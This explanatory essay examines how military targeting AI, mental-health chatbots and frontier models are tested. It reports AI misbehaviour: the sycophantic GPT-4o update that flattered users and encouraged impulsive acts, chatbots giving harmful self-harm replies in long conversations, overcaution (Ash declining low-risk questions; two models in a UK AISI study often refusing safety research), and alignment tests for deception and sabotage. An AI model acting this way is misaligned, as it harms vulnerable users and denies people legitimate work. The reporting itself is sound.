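Patriot crews relied on a computer to identify targets, and some researchers hoped that software could also judge whether a shot was lawful. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within a safe speed. It was meant to check every attack that an armed robot's control system proposed and block any that the laws of war forbid. The US Army's research office supported the work, and the team submitted a video with their paper.

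### How the governor decides

The governor sits between the robot's control system and its weapons. When the control system proposes an attack, the governor turns the available information into simple statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It then permits the attack only if four conditions hold:

1. The robot's certainty about what the target is exceeds a preset threshold.
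2. No prohibition applies. Most prohibitions come from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals.
3. At least one obligation applies. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when to fire on a particular mission.
4. Some combination of weapon and release point would keep the expected harm to civilians and buildings within a limit.

The limit on collateral damage depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justifies none, while a target rated 5 justifies even a high level. The team described these values as purely hypothetical.

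In one simulated mission, an unmanned aircraft carrying missiles and 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The team had set the control system to attack every enemy it identified, so the system proposes an attack. No prohibition applies, and one obligation requires the attack: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The governor then searches for a bomb release point. It rejects one that would damage the hospital and chooses one that spares both buildings, although the blast might kill the people in the taxi.

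The governor worked as its designers intended, but the simulation had already answered most of the difficult questions.

| Question | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|
| Are these vehicles an enemy convoy? | The simulation |
| Which building is a hospital, and which is full of people? | The simulation |
| Is the vehicle to the south a civilian taxi? | The simulation |
| How far from the blast would civilians be in danger? | Invented weapon data |
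| How much harm to civilians is acceptable? | An invented table |
| Where should the aircraft release the bomb? | The governor |

The simulation is good evidence that the governor could apply its rules to correct information, but it doesn't show what would happen if the information were wrong. If the aircraft's sensors mistook a wedding party for a convoy, the governor could follow all its rules and still permit the attack.

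### Two objections and Arkin's reply

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, argued that robots could not reliably tell combatants from civilians. He didn't think better cameras would be enough, because the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. Soldiers have to use context and common sense, because a man with a rifle may be guarding his sheep, and a fighter who is trying to surrender may still be holding a weapon. Sharkey also objected to describing the robots' software in moral terms, which encourage people to credit it with human judgment.

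The philosopher Andreas Matthias objected to the rules themselves. The laws of war and an army's rules of engagement are not the same as morality, so software could apply them perfectly and still do wrong. In the convoy mission, for example, "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is a military order, and no part of the governor assesses whether it is a good one.

Arkin had acknowledged the gap that worried Sharkey. He and his colleagues called accurate identification a "major assumption" of the research, and he believed engineers would eventually achieve it. He also thought robots should be compared with human soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear or anger. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. In a later paper for the United Nations, Arkin added that a human remains in the loop at the highest level, because the robot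 acts only in support of a mission that someone has given it.

The argument about self-protection is sound, but it applies equally to a drone pilot on another continent, who is also in no danger. Showing that robots behave better than soldiers would require a record of how both perform. The publisher of Arkin's 2009 book announced that the first steps towards robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity" were within reach. The simulated missions could not support this claim, because they included neither soldiers nor the task of identifying anyone.

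### Project Maven's accuracy

Armies have since adopted AI mostly to find and identify targets, a job that Arkin took for granted in his simulation. The best-known American example, Project Maven, began with a demonstration, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project. A Pentagon official paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017.

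Special operators in Somalia received the software by the end of that year, found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found it sometimes useful. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were still wrong.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a much better figure for an early trial in the Middle East, about 80% accuracy after one week. Both figures could be right, because they may measure different things. A program can score well because it finds nearly every truck in a video, but soldiers will unplug it if it also raises more false alarms than correct detections.

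Around 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps carried out the Army's first strike on a target found by AI. The program located and identified a tank on a training ground in North Carolina, and the corps destroyed it with a rocket. OODA Loop, quoting Bloomberg, reports that the colonel in charge of the corps's AI targeting keeps a picture of the burning tank in a conference room. "It showed us the art of the possible," he said. Tesla's director of Autopilot software defended the company's 2016 film in almost the same terms. A tank on an army's own training ground is much easier to identify than a fighter in a city.

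Later tests were closer to the real task. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a 2024 Bloomberg report, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the corps did so 84% of the time. Maven did worse outside deserts because its training data came largely from desert areas.

These figures are at least two years old, and the models have very probably improved. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of the programme, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its models now "meet or exceed" human performance. A commander would need to know which terrain and objects the comparison covered before relying on that claim. It would also help to know which mistakes the models still make, since overlooking a rocket launcher is a very different error from labelling a school bus as one.

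Software that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful because it can search far more images, but only if the analyst actually checks what it finds. Kraus quotes an officer saying "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

### What 90% accuracy meant for Lavender

Maven's published scores concern objects, but the Israeli military has used a system called Lavender to assess people in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender rated how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it had marked 37,000 people. According to these officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people about two weeks into the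 war and found that the system was correct in 90% of cases. The army then approved its wide use. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

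If the officers' account is accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 people marked did not belong to either group. That estimate comes from a sample of a few hundred, so if the staff checked 300 people, for instance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 70 to 140 per 1,000. At a 10% error rate, 3,700 of 37,000 marked people would have been marked by mistake.

A system can also be called "90% accurate" when most of the men it marks as fighters are not fighters. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 men are fighters, and a system classifies 90% of the fighters and 90% of the other men correctly. It marks 4,500 fighters and 9,500 other men, so about 680 of every 1,000 men it marks are not fighters. The reported check of Lavender covered people it had already marked, so the lower figure of 100 in every 1,000 applies there. But an officer who hears only that a system is "90% accurate" can't tell which kind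 of accuracy is meant.

The officers describe a real test on a random sample, but its result holds only as long as the system's task stays the same. One of Abraham's sources said that when the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the system started marking police officers and civil defence workers. The staff who checked the sample also had to decide who was a fighter. If they relied on the same intelligence as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes and counted them as successes. The 90% figure measures only whether the marked person was a fighter, not how many other people were in the building.

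### An independent tester for American weapons

Until 1983, each of the US armed services ran the final tests of its own weapons and reported the results. A service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon wants it to succeed, and members of both parties in Congress suspected that the services were making the tests too easy or presenting the results too favourably. That year, over the Pentagon's objections, Congress created a civilian Director of Operational Test and Evaluation so that the services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

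The director's office oversees operational tests, which differ from a developer's demonstration. Government testers run them under realistic conditions before full production begins, to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use. By law, the office must approve the test plans for every major programme. In an early case, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, in 1985 because operational tests had shown that it offered little improvement over existing weapons. The government had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

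In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The reorganisation also eliminated the unit for emerging technologies but added units for cyber and space.

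The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examined Patriot's record under the name it used until 2004, reviewed the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026). The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee than before, some in fields they didn't know well. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The number of programmes under their office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests and cancelled projects.

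The office's oversight was weakest for the fast-track programmes that the Pentagon uses to deliver weapons sooner. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110. The law doesn't explicitly require it to oversee such programmes, and its staff feared that the services would use the fast track to avoid operational tests. Defense News points out that GAO identified a risk but no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. With so few people looking, though, the lack of known cases is not very reassuring. In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) released a letter to Hegseth that called his decision "costly and reckless".

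The old system also had problems. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), GAO found that the Pentagon expected major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable capability. Test policies for most weapons spending made little provision for involving testers early or getting feedback from users throughout development. GAO made 13 recommendations to change this, and the Pentagon fully accepted seven. But GAO did not blame the testers for most delays. Programmes often start with unrealistic plans, and tests reveal the problem late. Cutting the number of testers would not make those plans more realistic.

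### Guidance on responsible AI

A 2021 Pentagon memo also set out six principles for what it calls responsible AI, including testing systems and monitoring them in use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, examined how well the Pentagon follows these principles. By February 2026, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI.

According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, such as software that recognises targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Most had taken at least first steps to follow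 the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to show how common these gaps are across the Pentagon. The division that promotes the principles was short of staff, with only three of its ten approved posts filled.

Monitoring matters especially for AI because an AI system's accuracy can change with its surroundings, as Maven's did outside the desert. A system that passed every test before deployment could become much less accurate when its unit moved to another country, and without monitoring the unit might not find out.

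### Drones in a competition and in the desert

The Pentagon now buys many small attack drones based on the results of competitions it calls Gauntlets. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) describes the second competition, held in Colorado. Military operators flew 23 models from 19 companies on 1,858 flights. All 11 models in the long-distance trials reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of the drones in the first competition had reached 10 kilometres. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first competition and plans to buy about 60,000 from the leading companies in the second.

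These competitions are much better evidence than a company's film because the buyer sets the tasks, soldiers fly the drones, and officials published a poor result from the first round. But they are still short, with the 23 models averaging 81 flights each. By the rule of three, a model with no failures in 81 flights could still have a failure rate of up to 3.7%, or about 2,200 failures in an order of 60,000 drones. An army might reasonably accept this for cheap drones that fly only once.

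An Army exercise in July 2026 put other equipment under more varied strain. Nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allies tested more than 90 technologies over ten days at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. The temperature approached 43°C. ifeng's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Wall Street Journal's coverage, describes overheated servers and batteries that ran down and would not recharge. Soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in ice water over failing antennas. The sun forced down a drone that should have stayed in the air, and drones lost their signal behind mountain peaks. A sergeant said one gust of wind could blow a drone into a hillside. Another drone took ten minutes to launch, though Ukrainian soldiers can launch one of similar size in under a minute.

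The failures in the desert show how much a trial can miss when it doesn't include the heat, wind and terrain of a likely war. They don't prove that the competition picked bad drones, because the exercise did not necessarily use the same ones. The exercise also served its purpose, since the Army learned about the failures outside combat. ifeng also reports successes in war, including an unmanned boat that rescued a helicopter crew during the campaign against Iran.

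A drone's range and heat resistance have little to do with whether it attacks the right person. For most drones, a pilot still makes that decision. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) finds that even the more autonomous ones need considerable human control. If future drones choose their own targets, drone competitions will have to measure how often they choose wrongly when civilians and friendly troops are among the possible targets.

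### The campaign against Iran

AI already had a large role in choosing targets in the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before the platform.

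GZERO Media (2026) reports, citing Manson, that language models raised the number of targets the platform could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day. The military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Manson worries that the steps before that decision now happen so fast that people are losing the ability to check them.

Simple arithmetic supports her. If 20 people are reviewing targets at any moment, day and night, they can spend about 29 minutes on each target at 1,000 targets a day, but less than six minutes at 5,000. The military would need 100 reviewers at a time to get back to 29 minutes. A commander can still approve every strike, but the approval provides less protection against a mistake by the software.

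The published totals for the campaign, like Waymo's mileage, show only how much the military used the system. Measuring how often it chose a wrong target would require counting the mistaken strikes and investigating which ones began with the software. Steckler concludes that AI made American airstrikes in Iran faster and more numerous but did not lead to strategic success.

### The 30-day rule and the case for speed

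In January 2026, before the campaign, the Pentagon published a strategy that requires it to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the demand for speed. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it did not name an office to ensure this or fund the work.

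Hegseth has defended this approach. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, meaning that the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops are in less danger. In January he said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This argument is serious, because a 12-year wait for a defence against drones may cause troop deaths that no test report will include. An opponent that adopts a useful tool first may also win battles with it.

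The argument works best for equipment whose failures mostly cost money, such as a cheap drone that doesn't take off. It works less well for software that selects targets, because Hegseth's comparison leaves out the people such software might wrongly select, who get none of the benefit of faster adoption. Troops may not benefit much either if the software is unreliable. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they warn that soldiers will learn to distrust and avoid a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, as the operators in Somalia did with Maven.

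Thirty days is long enough for some useful tests. If testers had 300 realistic targeting problems ready, with answers that the developer had never seen, they could test a new model on all of them in a day or two. By the rule of three, a model that made no serious mistakes would probably have an error rate below 1% on problems of that kind. Testing whether tired officers notice the model's mistakes is harder, because it requires ordinary users, realistic pressure and more time. Testers would have to repeat both tests for each new model.

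These tests require people to prepare the problems and run the trials. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose advanced models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry found no matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models. The Pentagon had also promised initial demonstrations of its main AI projects by July 2026. It missed the deadline, and by mid-August it had made no public statement about their progress.

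## Chatbots for people in distress

People in distress usually talk to whichever version of a chatbot the company is running that day, which may not be a version anyone has tested. An American charity learned this in 2023 with Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders.

### The two versions of Tessa

The original Tessa followed rules to choose among replies its designers had written in advance, so it could misinterpret a user's message but could not generate new advice. One of the researchers, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, told The Hospitalist that an earlier online programme had worked better when a human moderator gave feedback and encouragement. Moderators were too expensive to provide for everyone, and the team hoped a chatbot could do part of their job.

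*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial that compared a chatbot with a waiting list among 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen by 0.19 standard deviations more among the chatbot's users. With an effect of that size, the average user would improve more than about 58% of the waiting list, compared with 50% if the chatbot did nothing. The chatbot made no difference to depression or anxiety. The odds of staying free of an eating disorder were about twice as high among users, though the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 3.6 times.

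The trial is good evidence of a small benefit. But it compared the chatbot with no intervention rather than with a person, and its participants were women at risk, not people who were already ill.

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) decided to close its human helpline and keep offering its chatbot, Tessa. In late May, days before the helpline was due to close, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who once had an eating disorder, tried Tessa. It advised her to cut calories, weigh herself regularly and aim to lose weight every week, which is dangerous advice for many of the people NEDA serves. A psychologist got similar answers. NEDA took Tessa offline within about a day.

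According to NPR's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health* (2023), Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so the chatbot could compose new replies. Cass said its contract allowed this, but NEDA said nobody had told it about the change. The trial result was therefore still correct for the version tested, but NEDA's users were now using a different one.

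NEDA's chief executive said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that the charity had not seen such advice before. If someone had read all those conversations and found no such advice, and all had been with the new version, the rate of such advice would be below about 0.12% by the rule of three. Without such a review, the absence of complaints is weak evidence that such advice was rare.

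### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI tests new versions of ChatGPT before releasing them. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot much more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

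OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Results on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with other people's. The group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response.

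A test of whether users like a chatbot will tend to favor flattery, much as the blind ratings of moral advice may have favored good prose. OpenAI had made this problem worse in training by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating to check the result, so it could not show that the model had become too sycophantic.

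The testers' unease was vague, and a company cannot cancel every release whose tone someone dislikes, but the unease came from the only check that did not depend on a score. OpenAI published its account within a week, promised to test for sycophancy, and said it would block future releases over such warnings even when A/B tests looked good.

### Safeguards in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and became his "suicide coach". According to Fortune (2025), the chatbot sometimes offered him crisis resources but often did not, and OpenAI's own systems found 377 messages with self-harm content.

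Fortune also reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, about six times as often. These counts alone are weak evidence of harm, because a chatbot that keeps urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide each time. The content of the replies matters much more. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged Adam to seek help. Both accounts of the replies could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend help in one message and do harm in another.

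On the day of the suit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), acknowledging that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its own rules, because parts of its safety training can degrade as a conversation gets longer.

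Long conversations would be riskier even without this decline, because they give the model more chances to fail. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. The chance of at least one dangerous reply in 200 is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the chance per reply also rises as the conversation continues, the overall chance is higher.

According to Tech Policy Press, the Raines' suit says that OpenAI's moderation tool gave the last photograph Adam uploaded a self-harm risk of 0%, after months of conversations about suicide. A tool that scores one picture at a time can't take those conversations into account, whereas a friend who had read them would have seen the picture very differently.

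### Single-message and multi-turn scores

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published three weeks before the suit, shows how much the choice of test matters. It reports on two other models but includes GPT-4o for comparison. GPT-4o scored 100% on the company's standard test of replies about self-harm. On newer tests built from more realistic conversations, most with many turns, it scored 84.9% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves and 73.5% when they wanted instructions.

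OpenAI deliberately made the newer tests harder because its recent models got nearly everything right on the old ones, so the difference of 15 to 26 points doesn't measure the effect of conversation length. To isolate that effect, a tester would give the same model the same request at the start of a conversation and again after a hundred messages. Still, anyone who saw only the 100% score would have had no reason to expect problems.

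Independent work has found equally large differences between tests. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, ran several models on published safety tests. GPT-5.2 correctly handled nearly all the plainly dangerous requests in one test, and did as well in another that tried to extract suicide methods over several turns. In a third, 29% of its replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm were harmful. A company could truthfully advertise the first two results without mentioning the third.

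### A million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of a crisis. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the estimates into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
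|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added together. The estimates are also rough. OpenAI notes that when something is this rare, even an accurate detector may flag more people wrongly than correctly. The figures count people who brought a crisis to ChatGPT, but do not measure whether the chatbot caused it or made it better or worse.

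The company also announced that a new version of GPT-5 met its standards far more often than the August version. It reported the improvement in three ways. The next table converts each into a percentage drop in unsatisfactory replies.

| Area | Real traffic, estimated | Automated test | Judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 90% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
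| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 95% | 42% |

The automated results come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the October announcement. On the test for psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93%. OpenAI had built the test around cases its models were getting wrong, so the old version of the model was bound to score badly.

The clinicians found a 39% improvement, much less than the automated test did, even though they compared the new version with the older GPT-4o. Their figure should include some earlier progress, because OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The gap may be partly because the clinicians judged different conversations, and possibly also because OpenAI trained the model to follow the same guidelines that the automated test applies. The clinicians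 agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so their verdicts are also an imperfect standard.

OpenAI says unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real use, but it doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't work out how many people still get them. If 10% of the 1.2 million people used to get at least one such reply each week, a 65% reduction would leave 42,000 of them, while a starting rate of 1% would leave 4,200. The new version's 91% score on the automated test for suicide and self-harm can't be used to estimate the number, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

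### Tests with simulated users

Most of these tests use a fixed conversation and score the model's last reply. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* introduced another kind, in which a program plays a distressed user and responds to whatever the model writes. The test counts unsafe replies anywhere in the conversation. This is closer to real use, because a model's early mistakes can change what the user writes next.

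GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm, in both the fixed and the simulated conversations. OpenAI released it anyway, saying that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during trials with real users. In August, it did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the share of safe replies in simulated conversations about self-harm was 96.7% for the model then in use and 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of unsafe replies tripled. OpenAI again reported no increase in trials with real users, and promised to investigate why the simulations and the trials disagreed.

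These percentages are shares of replies, so the share of conversations with no unsafe reply is probably lower. If each simulated conversation had ten replies, a 90.1% rate would mean that 35% of conversations were entirely safe if failures were independent, or 90% if they all fell in the same few conversations. It is unclear from the card which is closer to the truth.

OpenAI may have been right to release the model. Programs that imitate distressed people can be unrealistic, and these are designed to provoke failures. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better than every version before June. But a trial with real users could easily miss the problem, since only about 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If 0.2% of the replies to those were normally unsafe, OpenAI would expect one unsafe reply in a trial of a million messages, or three if the rate tripled, and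 chance could easily hide the difference. The card doesn't give the size of the trial.

OpenAI has also worked on dangers that appear only gradually. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to the next, which might help with a case like the photograph in the Raines' suit. It reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but again gives no starting point, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported further gains on conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intention.

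Outsiders have published much less about how the newest models behave in long conversations. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on eight qualities, including recognising a crisis and resisting sycophancy. None did well on all eight. The strongest models tested included GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, and much of the benchmark consists of short tasks. A regulator who wants to know how the current ChatGPT behaves after 200 messages still depends mostly on OpenAI for that information.

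### Trials and real use of therapy chatbots

Many people who talk to a chatbot about their problems have no therapist, so too much distrust could keep them from getting help. In the best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave about half of them access to Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, and put the rest on a waiting list. By the eight-week follow-up, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, clearly more than on the waiting list.

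That benefit is much larger than Tessa's, but researchers watched the conversations and could step in when someone was in danger. The trial therefore measured the chatbot and its supervisors together, as Tesla's crash figures measure the software and the driver together. The trial was also too small to find rare harms. Even if none of about 100 users had come to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Some of the evidence for simpler, rule-based chatbots also covers only a short period. Sharp et al. (2025) tested a single-session chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment and say that its longer-term effectiveness needs more research.

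Ash, a commercial therapy chatbot, has something closer to a performance record. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for its maker, Slingshot AI, randomly sampled 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025. A language model flagged 800 of them for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Ash's safety classifier, a separate program that looks for such signs, had caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and found that 80 did involve risk. The chatbot itself had given the user crisis resources in 77 of those 80, but not in the other three, which were all about self-harm without suicidal intent.

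The failure rate depends heavily on the denominator:

| Three failures out of | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 conversations that the language model flagged | 0.38% |
| The 80 risky conversations that the classifier missed | 3.75% |

Stamatis and colleagues emphasise the 0.38% failure rate, but many of the 800 flagged conversations it is based on involved no risk. The 3.75% rate best describes how the chatbot did when it was the only safeguard left. That may still be a good result, and two of the three users affected got crisis resources in other conversations within days.

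The researchers also asked clinicians to read 600 randomly chosen conversations, which guards against cases that the language model overlooked. Six involved risk, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. The paper uses the rule of three to conclude that fewer than 0.5% of all conversations contain a missed crisis. This is correct, but only those six conversations tested how Ash responds to a crisis. A chatbot that failed in a third of crises would still have a 9% chance of responding correctly in all six.

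Giving someone a hotline number is only part of a good response, and the audit did not measure whether users got better. Some at-risk users were also hard to recognise. One had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency, and the safety classifier did not react when the user later wrote only in that code. Someone writing test questions would be unlikely to think of this, which is a good reason to study real conversations. However, outsiders cannot take a comparable sample of ChatGPT conversations.

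The label "built for mental health" is weak evidence that a chatbot will respond well to people in distress. Ash, one such chatbot, gave fewer harmful replies than the general-purpose models on most of the prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. But Xiong and colleagues found pronounced weaknesses in risky situations in the six specialised models they tested, which did not include Ash. Ash may also be too cautious. It directly answered only 5% of the suicide questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while GPT-5 answered all of them.

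### Lawsuits, a bankruptcy and new laws

More families have sued OpenAI since the Raines did. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) both allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into one week before GPT-4o's release in 2024. If this is true, some of the gaps in the tests resulted from haste rather than from the difficulty of testing long conversations. A trial could force OpenAI to disclose test results that outsiders have never seen, just as a lawsuit revealed how Tesla had made its film.

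Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters and became popular with teenagers, faced similar suits. The first was over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. By then, the company had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

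Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the states objected to the sale of users' conversations. In December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and would also get users' data, except the accounts and data of under-18s. Privacy is a strong reason to keep teenagers' conversations from a buyer. But those conversations are also the main record of how the service treated its most vulnerable users, and researchers could learn from them if a court or regulator arranged protected access.

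In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children from their chatbots. Illinois had banned the use of AI to provide therapy a month earlier, though people there can still confide in ChatGPT. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, from July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. The law as signed does not require them to report how many users needed a referral, so readers cannot tell from the referral count how many users a chatbot missed.

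## Safety tests of frontier AI models

Bad advice from a chatbot usually does harm only if someone acts on it. Developers now also offer their strongest models, known as frontier models, as agents that run programs, edit files and send messages for hours with little supervision. These agents can do harm directly, so before release developers try to find out whether they will deceive people or go beyond their instructions when they have the chance.

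### How developers test an agent's conduct

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, also tests frontier models. It separates capability tests, which measure what a model can do, from alignment tests, which must establish whether the model will misbehave given the opportunity. It considers alignment tests the much harder scientific problem.

Many alignment tests are staged scenarios. A tester writes a task that tempts the agent to misbehave, and a second model simulates believable results when the agent runs a command or sends an email, so the agent's actions affect nobody. Another model then searches the transcript for misconduct. Souly, Kirk and colleagues used simulated tests in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* to check whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed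 sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research.

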